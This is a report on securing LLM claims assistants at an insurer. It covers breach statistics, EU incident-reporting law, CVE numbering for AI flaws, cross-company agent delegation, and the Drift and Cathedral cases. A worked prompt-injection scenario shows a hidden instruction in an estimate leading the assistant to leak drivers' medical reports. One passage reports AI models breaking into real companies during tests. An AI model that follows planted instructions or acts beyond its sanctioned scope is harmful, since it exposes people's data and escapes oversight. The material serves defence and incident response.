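IBM (2025) reported that 20% of organisations had a breach due to unapproved AI tools. The 2026 edition's figure is 43%, but it is unclear what this is a percentage of. Cybersecurity Dive describes it as a share of security incidents, and several accounts refer to incidents "involving" unapproved AI, which is broader than breaches it caused. Some of the increase may be real, since more employees now use these tools. Some may come from the wording or from investigators who have learned to ask about chatbots. Better auditing is a less likely explanation, as the share of firms that regularly check for unapproved AI fell from 34% to 29%.

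Sources also disagree about which organisations the finding on policies covers. The finding is that 68% had no finished AI governance policy (35% had none and 33% were still writing one). Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) applies the 68% to organisations with an AI-related incident, while Emerging Europe applies it to all 602 organisations. Emerging Europe's reading is more likely, because IBM's announcement a year earlier gave the equivalent figure, 63%, for breached organisations in general.

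On either reading, the figure can't show whether policies prevent breaches. For that, the 2026 study would need a matching group of firms that had no breach, asked the same questions about policies in force before the period began. The UK Cyber Security Breaches Survey can't supply this comparison because its population and question were different.

### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

In ordinary security, insurance claims come closer to measuring harm. Pye Tait Consulting cites a UK National Cyber Security Centre finding that organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims than others with the same policy, based on 2022 claims. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* now gives a figure of 92%. In a speech on the scheme's tenth anniversary, the government presented that figure as proof that the scheme works.

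Claims data are better than opinions because a claim costs money and an insurer checks it. Comparing holders of the same policy also removes some differences in cover. But firms choose whether to get certified, and careful firms may be more likely to do so. In this invented example, certification has no effect at all:

| | Careful firms (1% claim) | Careless firms (6% claim) | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
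| 1,000 certified firms | 900 | 100 | 15 |
| 1,000 uncertified firms | 100 | 900 | 55 |

In the example, certified firms make 73% fewer claims entirely because of which firms choose to certify. This assumes that careful firms are much more likely to certify than others, so it would be surprising if selection explained all of an 80% or 92% gap. In the evaluation's survey, 35% of current and former certificate holders said they first joined mainly because government contracts required it, which weakens the link between certification and carefulness. But firms that win government contracts may differ from their competitors in other ways.

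The evaluation could not settle the matter. Pye Tait surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. It reached the first group largely through the companies that certify them, so it could not calculate a response rate. Most of the second group came from a telephone survey in which 6% of the organisations contacted took part. Because attacks are infrequent and firms may hide them, the evaluators relied on other measures, including confidence. Of the certificate holders, 91% said the scheme had made them more confident that they were protected from a common attack. But the organisations without certificates were similarly confident in their security, and the evaluators thought this was probably overconfidence.

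The evidence for the controls themselves is firmer. Pye Tait cites a 2015 evaluation by Such and colleagues, in which the five controls mitigated 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities examined and none were mitigated without them. This supports the design of the controls, but it is weaker evidence on whether certified firms keep them switched on all year. It provides no evidence on prompt injection, which did not exist as a threat in 2015.

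### A study that could measure the effect

Pye Tait considered surveying organisations before certification and again at least a year later. This design controls for lasting differences between firms, but many firms tighten security just after a bad incident. Their next year would probably be better even without certification, so the comparison would overstate the certificate's effect.

Random assignment avoids both problems. A cyber underwriter is well placed to try it, because it insures many firms and sees their claims. It could identify policyholders that use LLM assistants with access to customer data, and offer a randomly chosen half free help with limiting permissions, restricting recipients and reviewing logs. The other half would be offered the same help a year later. The underwriter would compare the two halves in full, including firms that declined the help, because the firms that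 accept are likely to be the careful ones.

The study would have to be large. If 4% of firms have a serious incident in a year and the help cuts that to 2%, the study needs about 1,140 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If only half the firms accept the help, the rate in the group offered it falls to 3%, and each group needs about 5,300 firms. Outside investigators would also have to search both groups' logs in the same way, without knowing which firms had received help. Otherwise, the helped firms would look worse because their better logging would reveal more incidents.

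A smaller trial could measure resistance to attack directly. Testers would plant an invented customer record at each firm and, with the firm's permission, try to extract it using the same set of malicious emails. If the record leaked at 40% of the firms that received no help and 20% of those that did, about 80 firms in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The underwriter could finish this trial within months and use the result to decide whether the larger one, which would measure real losses, is worth the cost.

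## Reporting incidents and vulnerabilities

An incident is a security failure that has already happened, such as an insurer's claims assistant emailing a driver's medical report to the wrong person. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could use to cause such a leak, even if nobody has yet. Regulators and claimants need to hear about an incident within hours or days. A vulnerability report goes first to whoever can fix the weakness, and the details usually stay private until they have had time to fix it.

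One attack can require both kinds of report. Suppose a hidden instruction makes the insurer's assistant send a driver's medical report to a garage. The head of claims had accepted this risk for a month in the insurer's risk register, and the month is not yet over.

### The first hours of a suspected leak

At 09:00 on a Tuesday, a garage phones an insurer to ask why it received a customer's medical report. By 10:00 the CISO's staff have found the email. An intruder with access to the garage's mailbox had added a hidden instruction to the garage's estimate template. The assistant had followed the instruction, and a busy handler had approved the attachment.

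CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) focuses on what AI changes about incident response, above all the evidence, and leaves the rest to existing guides. A model may give different answers to the same input, so investigators can't count on recreating an incident later. CoSAI therefore recommends that firms keep the model's raw output along with the system prompt, input and settings. It also recommends logging the documents retrieved and an identifier that links the steps of a session.

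If staff replay the estimate ten times and the assistant never sends the report, the estimate could still be the cause. An instruction that works one time in ten has a 35% chance of failing in all ten replays. The original session log would show whether the estimate was the cause.

CoSAI advises making forensic copies before containment. That is the right order for steps that destroy evidence, such as clearing an assistant's memory or rewriting its instructions. But copying takes time, and the assistant could send more reports in the meantime. Revoking the email connector's credentials destroys no evidence, so the CISO should do that first, then have the vendor copy the session records before anyone changes the prompts or filters.

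In CoSAI's sample RACI table, the incident commander consults legal staff before taking a model offline. Under the insurer's own table, the CISO can do this alone, which is safer while the assistant is still sending email. The assistant can keep summarising claims if handlers send every reply themselves and check the summaries against the original documents.

The staff then search other claims for the same instruction. They have to search the text the model received, because white text is invisible on the estimates. By 13:00 they know that 12 drivers' reports went to the garage over two weeks.

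### Which laws require notice

Five EU laws could apply, but they cover different companies:

| Law | Trigger | Deadlines | Who reports in the example | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 33 and 34 | Breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours to the authority; affected people without undue delay if the risk is high | Insurer | Since May 2018 |
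| DORA, Article 19 | Major ICT-related incident | 4 hours after classing it as major, normally within 24 hours of awareness; second report within 72 hours of the first; final report within a month of the second | Insurer | Since January 2025 |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month after the notification | Vendor or model provider, if covered | Since October 2024, through national laws |
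| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or severe incident affecting a product's security | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, then a final report | Vendor, if it sells a covered product | Since 11 September 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Probably nobody | In practice, from December 2027 |

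Under the GDPR the insurer is the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data. It became aware of the breach at 10:00 on Tuesday, so it has until 10:00 on Friday to notify the data protection authority. It can supply missing details later. Because medical reports are sensitive, it should assume that the risk to the 12 drivers is high and tell them about the breach. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches. The insurer's lawyers should check the current text before writing a deadline into the incident plan.

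DORA is harder to apply. An incident is major if it affects critical services and meets one of two tests. Either there was successful, malicious and unauthorised access that may lead to data loss, or the incident crossed at least two other thresholds, such as affecting more than 10% of the clients who use the service or costing more than €100,000. Twelve drivers won't reach the 10% threshold, so the classification depends largely on whether a hidden instruction counts as unauthorised access. This is unclear because the attacker never logged in, and the same problem arises with cyber insurance policies. The cautious reading is that a hidden instruction does count, since the attacker obtained data they had no right to. If the insurer classes the incident as major at 14:00, its first report is due by 18:00.

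The suppliers' duties depend on what they sell. NIS2 may cover the vendor as a cloud or managed service provider, unless it is a small company. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of products with digital elements, so a vendor that supplies a connector for the insurer to install is more likely to fall under it than one that sells only a hosted service. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), the final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and the final report on a severe incident is due within a month of the 72-hour notification. A manufacturer files through one platform, which passes the report to the relevant national response teams and ENISA.

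Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains. The claims assistant is probably not a high-risk system. Article 73 will probably have little practical effect until the high-risk rules start to apply, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* puts at December 2027 at the earliest. A European Commission page on draft guidance for Article 73 gives August 2026 as the start date, but it predates the postponement of those rules. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

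### Telling suppliers, claimants and the public

The insurer should phone the vendor as soon as it confirms the leak, without waiting for any contractual notice period, because the vendor holds some of the logs. The vendor's other customers may also be receiving estimates with the same hidden text. CoSAI notes that firms often need to remove personal data from AI incident reports and should disclose vulnerabilities to the AI provider. The insurer can share the hidden instruction, the connector settings and the model version without naming any driver.

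The drivers need to know what went to whom, what could happen as a result and what the insurer is doing about it. DORA also requires the insurer to inform clients when a major incident affects their financial interests.

None of these laws generally requires the insurer to publish the technical details. Publishing the instruction before the vendor has blocked medical reports from being sent to garages would help other attackers. After the fix, a public account would let other insurers check their own assistants. The vendor may also need to file a vulnerability report.

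### How a vulnerability gets a CVE number

A CVE number is a shared name for a vulnerability, so researchers, vendors and customers know they are discussing the same one. It does not indicate how severe or urgent the vulnerability is. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers. Many of these organisations are software suppliers that assign numbers for their own products.

Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the authority with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier, gets the first chance to assign a CVE number to a flaw. If the flaw is already public and that authority refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a higher-level body decides whether it is a vulnerability and, if so, has another authority assign the number. The record must name at least one affected product and link to a public reference, and it should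 list the fixed versions. An authority must not refuse a number solely because the product uses AI.

The vulnerability reporting system can handle prompt injection when the application has a definite flaw. GCVE's database page *CWE 1427* includes such a case in GitLab, a software development platform. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (an entry in a project's task list). The record lists the affected versions, starting with 16.0, and the releases that fix the flaw (17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2), so a GitLab administrator can check whether the installed version needs updating.

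The claims assistant's connector could have a similar record. The connector allows medical reports to be sent to any address in the claim file, and the vendor can change this behaviour in a numbered release.

### Why model behaviour fits badly

The model's tendency to follow the hidden instruction is much harder to record. The insurer can't check whether it has an affected model version unless the vendor's application requests a fixed one. The model provider also has no complete patch to offer.

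A CVE record can list a product as affected, unaffected or unknown, but has no status for one that is affected less often, as when a new model version cuts an attack's success rate from 2% to 0.5%. The CVE Program lets authorities treat the weakness left by an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability, which could mean a new CVE number for every model release. Results also vary between runs, so one researcher may reproduce an attack that another can't on the same version. An instruction that gets past a filter usually counts as a vulnerability only if the supplier claimed to detect that specific pattern.

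NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that most proposed CVEs for models really describe flaws in the surrounding software, or properties that all models share. NVIDIA, which sells AI chips and software, compares this to SQL injection, where the fault lies in the application, not the database. The comparison is imperfect because, of the two problems, only SQL injection has a complete fix. But the conclusion makes sense for the claims assistant, because the vendor can fix the connector and every customer would benefit. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, a model deliberately poisoned during training, because users can identify that file and stop using it.

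Under the CVE rules, if several products are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality, each gets its own number when there is a secure way to use that functionality. Otherwise, they all share one. A model can be used fairly safely to draft text that a person checks, which favours numbering each application separately. Someone who thinks no model can safely read strangers' email could argue for a single number, but it would apply to nearly every LLM, and the insurer couldn't tell from it what to update.

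### Proposals for AI-specific reporting

Zafran, a security vendor, argues that AI-specific problems take longer to fix after discovery because they lack CVE-like identifiers. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard report form for AI flaws, wider disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and better ways to send reports to everyone affected. The last proposal matters because an attack on one model often works on others, whereas a CVE report goes mainly to the supplier of one product.

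Other schemes collect incidents. The AI Incident Database takes reports from the public, and MITRE ATLAS accepts accounts of attacks. The OECD has a common reporting framework for AI incidents, and the European Commission wants to align the EU's approach with it.

The argument for using existing channels is that they already have staff, rules and legal force. Japan's AI safety institute (AISI) takes this approach in a framework that extends firms' existing incident response to AI. Under a new scheme, the insurer would also have to complete another form during the busiest hours of an incident. CoSAI already describes reporting mechanisms as fragmented.

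Existing channels are enough for the connector flaw and the leak of personal data, but not for the model's behaviour. A useful report of that behaviour would include the exact instruction, the model version and date, the tools connected, the number of attempts, and how many succeeded. Suppliers could add these fields to their current vulnerability forms without creating a new institution. Passing reports between competing model providers is harder and may need a coordinator.

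### More flaws found than fixed

The CVE system is under strain even without a new category of reports. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. The tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws.

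VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of these flaws. Because that share has stayed stable, twice as many flaws means about 1,400 exploited instead of 670. Google's researchers also found an increase, though their count is much lower. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports 141 exploited vulnerabilities between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

Fixing the flaws takes longer than finding them. Anthropic uses its models to search open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, and publishes a ledger of the results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

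| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside experts | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Marked as disclosed | 5,087 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the figures damning and notes that the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes in two months. The 217 fixes are 0.6% of all candidates. A fairer comparison is with the 5,087 disclosed, since maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them, and this gives about 4%. VulnCheck suspects that a bug in the ledger inflates that number.

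The gap is real, but the ledger also seems to miss some fixes, so its count of 217 is probably too low. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports an Anthropic tally of 629 confirmed patches among the same number of flaws, or 12%, without explaining the difference. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger never includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products.

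Checking reports is a large part of the work. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that its models had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities by October, but people had reviewed only about 6,000. VulnCheck objects that the service moves the checking to maintainers. Of the 34 published reports on curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, its maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

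At a forum in July, the CVE Program (2026) heard similar complaints about duplicates, false positives and long AI-written reports. Speakers wanted people who report flaws to include evidence and a proposed patch. AI can also help fix flaws. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One described AI-generated fixes, about 80% of which needed no changes, although people still reviewed them. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws they find, if people validate the findings and the companies offer fixes where feasible.

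Suppliers will also have less time to fix flaws before the details are published. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws, and to 45 for others. Attackers may find the same flaws with their own models, so keeping a flaw secret for a long time protects customers less than it used to. But a vendor that needs 60 days to update a library in its email connector would leave the insurer exposed for a month after publication. The insurer should ask how long the vendor's last few urgent fixes took, and give priority to flaws that a stranger can reach by emailing the claims address.

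### How unreported incidents distort later threat reports

Public databases miss leaks that nobody notices and those that a firm judges to fall below the legal threshold for reporting. Reports to regulators are usually confidential. The GDPR requires firms to document every personal data breach, including those they don't have to report, but outside researchers can't normally see those records.

Missing reports do more than make the total too small, because some kinds of incident go unreported more often than others. In this invented example, prompt injection causes most of the incidents but appears to be a minor problem:

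| Cause | Actual incidents | Share reported | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 60 | 10% | 6 |
| Lost laptops | 40 | 80% | 32 |

Prompt injection accounts for 60% of the actual incidents but only 16% of the reported ones. If better logs or a new law raised its reporting rate from 10% to 30%, the published count would rise from 6 to 18 even if the number of attacks stayed the same. A firm that relied on the first count would spend too little on securing its assistant. The increase might also lead a firm to think attackers had suddenly changed their methods.

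The wording of a report also affects how researchers classify the incident. If the insurer mentioned only that a handler approved the wrong attachment, a researcher would count its leak as human error. Researchers already have trouble identifying AI cases. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, built a system of AI agents to separate attacks on models from supply-chain flaws and non-AI flaws in CVE records. The insurer can help by naming both the hidden instruction and the handler's approval in its report, and sending an anonymised account to MITRE ATLAS or the AI Incident Database.

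## Gaps when a system spans several organisations

So far the claims assistant has worked only with the insurer's own mailbox and database. Suppose the insurer now lets it book repairs. A national repair company runs its own agent, which quotes prices and schedules work, and a third firm sells a connector that carries messages between insurers and repairers. Nobody has to phone a garage to book a repair, but the driver's data and the insurer's authority now pass through companies the insurer did not choose.

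### One repair request

A handler approves a repair of up to €1,200 on one claim and asks the assistant to book it. The assistant sends the connector the claim number, some photos and the driver's phone number. The connector forwards them to the repair company's agent, which orders a door from a parts dealer and replies with a date.

Repairers often ask for more photos, so the connector also holds an access token for the claims database. An access token is a stored credential that lets one service use another without a password. The insurer issued this token at installation, and it covers all 3,000 open repair claims.

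| Handover | User's identity | Purpose | Limits on permission | Who has a log | Who can revoke access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handler to assistant | Handler's login, then the assistant's account | Recorded in the claim file | One claim, €1,200 | Insurer, vendor | Insurer |
| Assistant to connector | Insurer's name only | A sentence in the message | Token covers 3,000 claims | Vendor, connector firm | Insurer, if it knows about the token |
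| Connector to repair company's agent | Connector's account | The same sentence, perhaps shortened | €1,200, but only as text | Connector firm, repair company | Connector firm |
| Repair company's agent to parts dealer | Repair company's account | An order for a door | None from the insurer | Repair company, dealer | Repair company |

The handler's identity is lost first, because the database records a request from the assistant's account and the repair company records one from the connector's. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance note in which 43% of organisations used shared accounts for agents and 31% let agents work under a person's login. Either practice would make it hard to establish which handler approved a repair. The percentages are rough because the note combines vendor-sponsored surveys that used different methods.

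The purpose does travel with the request, but no system enforces it. The repair company could use the driver's phone number to advertise tyres.

The insurer can enforce the spending limit with a rule in ordinary code, but the repair company receives it only as a phrase in a message, which an LLM may overlook. If the repair company's agent finds a bent hinge and orders €1,900 of parts, nothing stops the order, and the two companies then have to argue over who pays the €700 above the limit.

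Revoking access affects only what happens afterwards. The insurer can cancel the connector's token, but the repair company keeps the photos it has already received, and the door is still on its way.

The repair company's reply enters the assistant's input from a known business partner, so the insurer may scrutinise it less than a stranger's email. But an attacker could hide an instruction in the parts dealer's product listing, and the repair company's agent could copy it into the reply. The insurer can't tell who wrote the text, so it can't apply David C's rule that an LLM should have only the privileges of the text's author.

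### What falls between the companies

An attack can look like normal activity to every company in this chain. If an intruder at the connector firm uses the token to copy claim files, the insurer's log shows a permitted account reading claims, as it does every day. Krebs on Security (2025) cites Joshua Wright of the security company Counter Hack, who says such attacks often go undetected because the intruder uses only access that somebody has already granted.

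An attack by an AI model may go unnoticed by both the company that developed the model and the company attacked. In July 2026 Anthropic found that its models had gone onto the internet and broken into real companies three times during tests of their hacking skills. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), neither Anthropic nor the companies had noticed, and Anthropic's explanation involved a third-party company. Anthropic had checked its records only because OpenAI had made a disclosure of its own the week before.

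Contracts leave gaps too. The insurer has contracts with the vendor and the repair company, but the repair contract may date from before either side used agents and cover only prices and workmanship. The connector firm's contract is with the vendor, so if the firm loses the token, the insurer can't demand its logs and has to request them through the vendor. The driver has a contract only with the insurer.

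The insurer may not know which companies are involved further down the supply chain. For example, the connector firm might store its tokens with a hosting company and use another company's model to convert messages between formats. In the UK government's 2025/2026 survey, only 15% of businesses reviewed the risks from even their immediate suppliers.

An investigation needs records from several of these companies. If four companies each have an 80% chance of still holding the relevant record, and the chances are independent, the chance that all four have it is 41%. Investigators must also match up the records, which is difficult if each company gives the same request a different number. Stojan also cites a February survey of 300 business leaders by the security vendor Arkose Labs, in which 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident.

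Finally, several of the companies may depend on the same model. Suppose the assistant, the connector and the repair company's agent use three different models, each unavailable on a random 1% of days. All three would fail together on about one day in a million. If they shared a model, they would fail together on three or four days a year. The insurer can ask its own vendor which model it uses, but it has no right to ask the repair company's vendor.

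A shared model also weakens any check that one agent makes on another, since a malicious instruction that works on the first is likely to work on the second. Using different models helps less here than with outages, because attacks on one model often succeed against others. Choosing the best available model makes sense for a single insurer, but if most insurers choose the same one, a flaw in it becomes an industry-wide problem that no single insurer can fix.

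### The theft of Drift's access tokens

Drift was an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to answer visitors and find possible customers. Its owner, Salesloft, held access tokens that connected Drift to the other software those companies used, most importantly Salesforce, where many firms keep sales and support records. In August 2025, thieves used stolen tokens to copy data from those records.

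| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March to June | Intruders have access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing code |
| 8 to 18 August | Thieves copy data from customers' Salesforce records |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce cancel the tokens, and Salesloft publishes a notice |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft tell the internet company Cloudflare that it is affected |
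| 26 August | Google publishes an advisory |
| 28 August | Google extends its warning to every service connected to Drift |
| 2 September | Cloudflare tells its own customers |

Google's advisory *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the thieves mainly wanted credentials. The text of support requests was valuable because people paste passwords and tokens into it. Cloudflare (2025) found 104 of its tokens in the text stolen from it and replaced them all, though it saw no sign of misuse. The thieves also read email in a few Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift.

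Google estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift attacks hit Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler*. The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 that had confirmed by September that they were affected. That count is a minimum, because other victims may not know about the theft or may not have disclosed it.

The attackers needed only the tokens, and no published account describes anyone tricking the chatbot. Even a perfect defence against prompt injection would therefore not have helped. Drift was dangerous because hundreds of companies had delegated authority to it and Salesloft stored that authority in one place.

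It isn't entirely clear who noticed the breach first. Salesloft wrote on 20 August that it had detected a security issue in Drift that day. UpGuard, a security vendor, credits Salesforce with first identifying the breach at one victim, the email security company Proofpoint. Both accounts can be true, since Salesforce may have spotted one victim's losses while Salesloft found the wider problem.

The warnings were slow and at first incomplete. Salesloft's notice asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, as Krebs on Security points out, did not mention the stolen tokens. Salesloft also said that customers without a Salesforce connection were unaffected, which turned out to be wrong. Thieves took Cloudflare's data on 17 August. Cloudflare learned of the theft six days later, and its customers ten days after that. Those customers had no contract with Salesloft and may never have heard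 of Drift.

Elastic, a software company that used Drift, received no notification but investigated anyway and found one exposed email account. SpyCloud, a security company, had already stopped using Drift but still lost data, presumably because a token still worked after the contract ended. Thieves also tried a stolen token at the identity company Okta. They failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses, a restriction that worked without Salesloft having to notice the theft.

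Salesloft traced the theft to its GitHub account, but CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* lists questions the company had not answered, including how the intruders entered that account and why the tokens were in Drift's cloud environment. If Salesloft had kept logs for only 90 days, it would have lost those from before late May by the time it published its notice.

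People also disagreed about who stole the data. A group on the messaging service Telegram claimed responsibility, but a Google analyst told Krebs on Security there was no compelling evidence linking the theft to any known group. In October, Bloomberg's *Salesforce Tells Clients It Won’t Pay Hackers for Extortion* (2025) reported that Salesforce had received credible intelligence that a group called ShinyHunters planned to release data from the incident. Having the data would not prove that the group stole it.

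Courts have not settled who should pay. *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach* (Caulder, 2025) reports a proposed class action in Georgia against Salesloft and AppFolio, another software company. *Judge consolidates Salesforce data breach class actions in Northern California* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that a judge combined 13 suits against Salesforce. Google had found no vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform, and Salesforce asked the court in May 2026 to dismiss the case. The docket for *In Re Salesforce Customers Security Incident Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California) lists a hearing for 29 October. It is unclear how much of the case concerns Drift, because criminals also stole Salesforce data in 2025 by tricking employees over the phone.

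In 2026, Salesloft, which had merged with a competitor, began shutting down Drift and referring its customers to another AI company (destinationCRM, *Clari + Salesloft Partners with 1mind*, 2026). Customers who accept the referral will have to decide again which of their systems a chat agent may access.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

Cathedral, a US startup a few months old, sells AI security tools to government agencies and companies. In October 2026 it told Anthropic that its own AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems through flaws in another company's business software. *Former DOGE Staffers’ New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises a Washington Post account of Cathedral's draft report. According to that account, the agents took less than 12 hours to find routes to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack,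 a workplace chat service.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of its sales, personnel and IT systems. These held business contact details for customers and partners, and some basic user account records. Anthropic said the researchers did not reach source code, model weights (the files that make up a trained model) or users' conversations with Claude.

Anthropic and Cathedral both had a part in the discovery. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic ended the access the same day. Since the spokesperson said only "some", it is unclear how much Anthropic would have found alone. A Chinese news report, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), adds that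 Anthropic informed federal officials and switched the software off until its supplier confirmed a fix.

Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about what the test showed and whether it was fair. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic says Cathedral broke the rules by not disclosing everything it did, and exaggerated the danger to national security. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to a minimum, as good research practice requires. Anthropic also says Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, which would make the 12-hour figure less impressive.

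Each side has something to gain from its version. Cathedral sells protection against such attacks, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in an earlier dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic needs to reassure its customers. The Post therefore asked Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, to review the report. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better, but he recognised that connected third-party applications are a difficult problem for everyone.

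Anthropic's account, if correct, suggests why suppliers matter so much. Attempts to get through Anthropic's own software failed for days, and the way in was a product that someone else wrote. Other companies that use the product would need its supplier to warn them, because they have no contract with Anthropic or Cathedral. Anthropic responded faster than Cloudflare did in the Drift case, but the comparison is unfair to Cloudflare because Cathedral reported itself, while the thieves in the Drift case tried to hide.

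### Identity and permissions that travel with a request

A verifiable agent identity would let the repair company check which agent sent a request, who runs it and whom it represents. This would close the gap at the second and third handovers, where the connector's account replaces everyone else's. Few agents offer one today. According to Stojan, 97.7% of the agent sessions that Arkose Labs classed as legitimate carried no verified statement of what the agent was or whom it represented. Arkose did the classification itself and sells tools for telling agents apart, but even a large error would leave the share high.

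Standards work is at an early stage. CoSAI published a paper on agent identity and access in April 2026 and has a group working on agent credentials. Companies would have to agree on whose identity certificates to accept, which small repairers may find costly. Giving the repair company the handler's name would raise a fair privacy objection, since the company doesn't need it. A reference number that only the insurer can link to the handler would be enough.

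Identity checks alone would not have stopped the Drift theft, because the tokens were genuine. Existing internet standards can tie a token to a secret key held by its rightful owner, so a copied token is useless without the key. This helps only if the thief can't steal the token and the key from the same place.

Narrowing the delegated access at each step would do more. The insurer would give the connector a token that covers one claim and expires in two days. The connector would exchange it for a weaker one that lets the repair company see photos but not the driver's address, and the parts dealer would get no access to the claim. If thieves struck while the connector firm had 20 bookings in progress, they could reach 20 claims instead of 3,000, even if nobody noticed the theft for weeks.

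The technology partly exists. OAuth Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, lets a service swap one token for another meant for the next recipient. The new token can name the current actor, the person it acts for and any earlier actors. However, the standard does not require the new token to carry fewer permissions, and it bars the recipient from using the earlier actors to decide on access. Macaroons, a type of token that Google researchers described in 2014, let any holder add restrictions but not remove them, so they cannot gain permissions as they are passed on.

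The difficulty is getting every company to understand the same restrictions. A parts dealer's system can't enforce "no more than €1,200 on this claim" unless the companies have agreed a format for it. Short-lived tokens also create a new dependence, since repair bookings stop if the insurer's token service fails. Honest work sometimes needs wider permission, as with the bent hinge. The agent would then have to go back to the handler, which adds a day but is probably what the insurer would want for an extra €700.

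The insurer can do part of this without waiting for these standards. It can copy Okta and accept the connector's token only from the connector firm's network addresses, replace the token regularly and limit it to claims with a repair in progress.

### Inventories of components and connections

A software bill of materials lists the parts of a program. For AI, the list should include the model, its version and its training data. Two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, already have fields for these. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to draw up a bill of materials from December 2027, but it only has to cover top-level components, and manufacturers don't have to publish it.

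With an inventory, the insurer could identify its suppliers' suppliers and check whether the assistant and the repair company's agent use the same model. A list that covers only the top level may not allow either, and any list would become outdated if a model version changed without notice. CoSAI has published guidance on signing model files so that users can detect tampering, and is preparing a way to grade how well firms protect those files. Suppliers may object that a detailed list helps attackers and competitors, so the insurer might have to agree to keep it confidential.

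After the Drift theft, customers needed to know which systems Drift could enter, which a list of components would not have shown. Elastic could check quickly because it knew where it used Drift, and Cloudflare disconnected every outside service from Salesforce, then reconnected them one by one. The insurer should therefore also list every token it has issued, with its holder, the systems it can access, its owner inside the firm and its expiry date. The list must include tokens issued to former suppliers, or it will miss cases such as SpyCloud's.

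### Contracts and joint exercises

Passing obligations down through contracts is an old technique that needs no new technology. The insurer requires the vendor to impose certain terms on the connector firm, which imposes them on its own suppliers. For the repair booking, useful terms would require firms to record a shared request number in every log, keep logs for a minimum time, cancel a token within an hour of being asked, and delete all tokens when a customer leaves. Where national law allows it, the vendor's contract with the connector firm can also let the insurer enforce these terms directly, even though the insurer has no contract with that firm.

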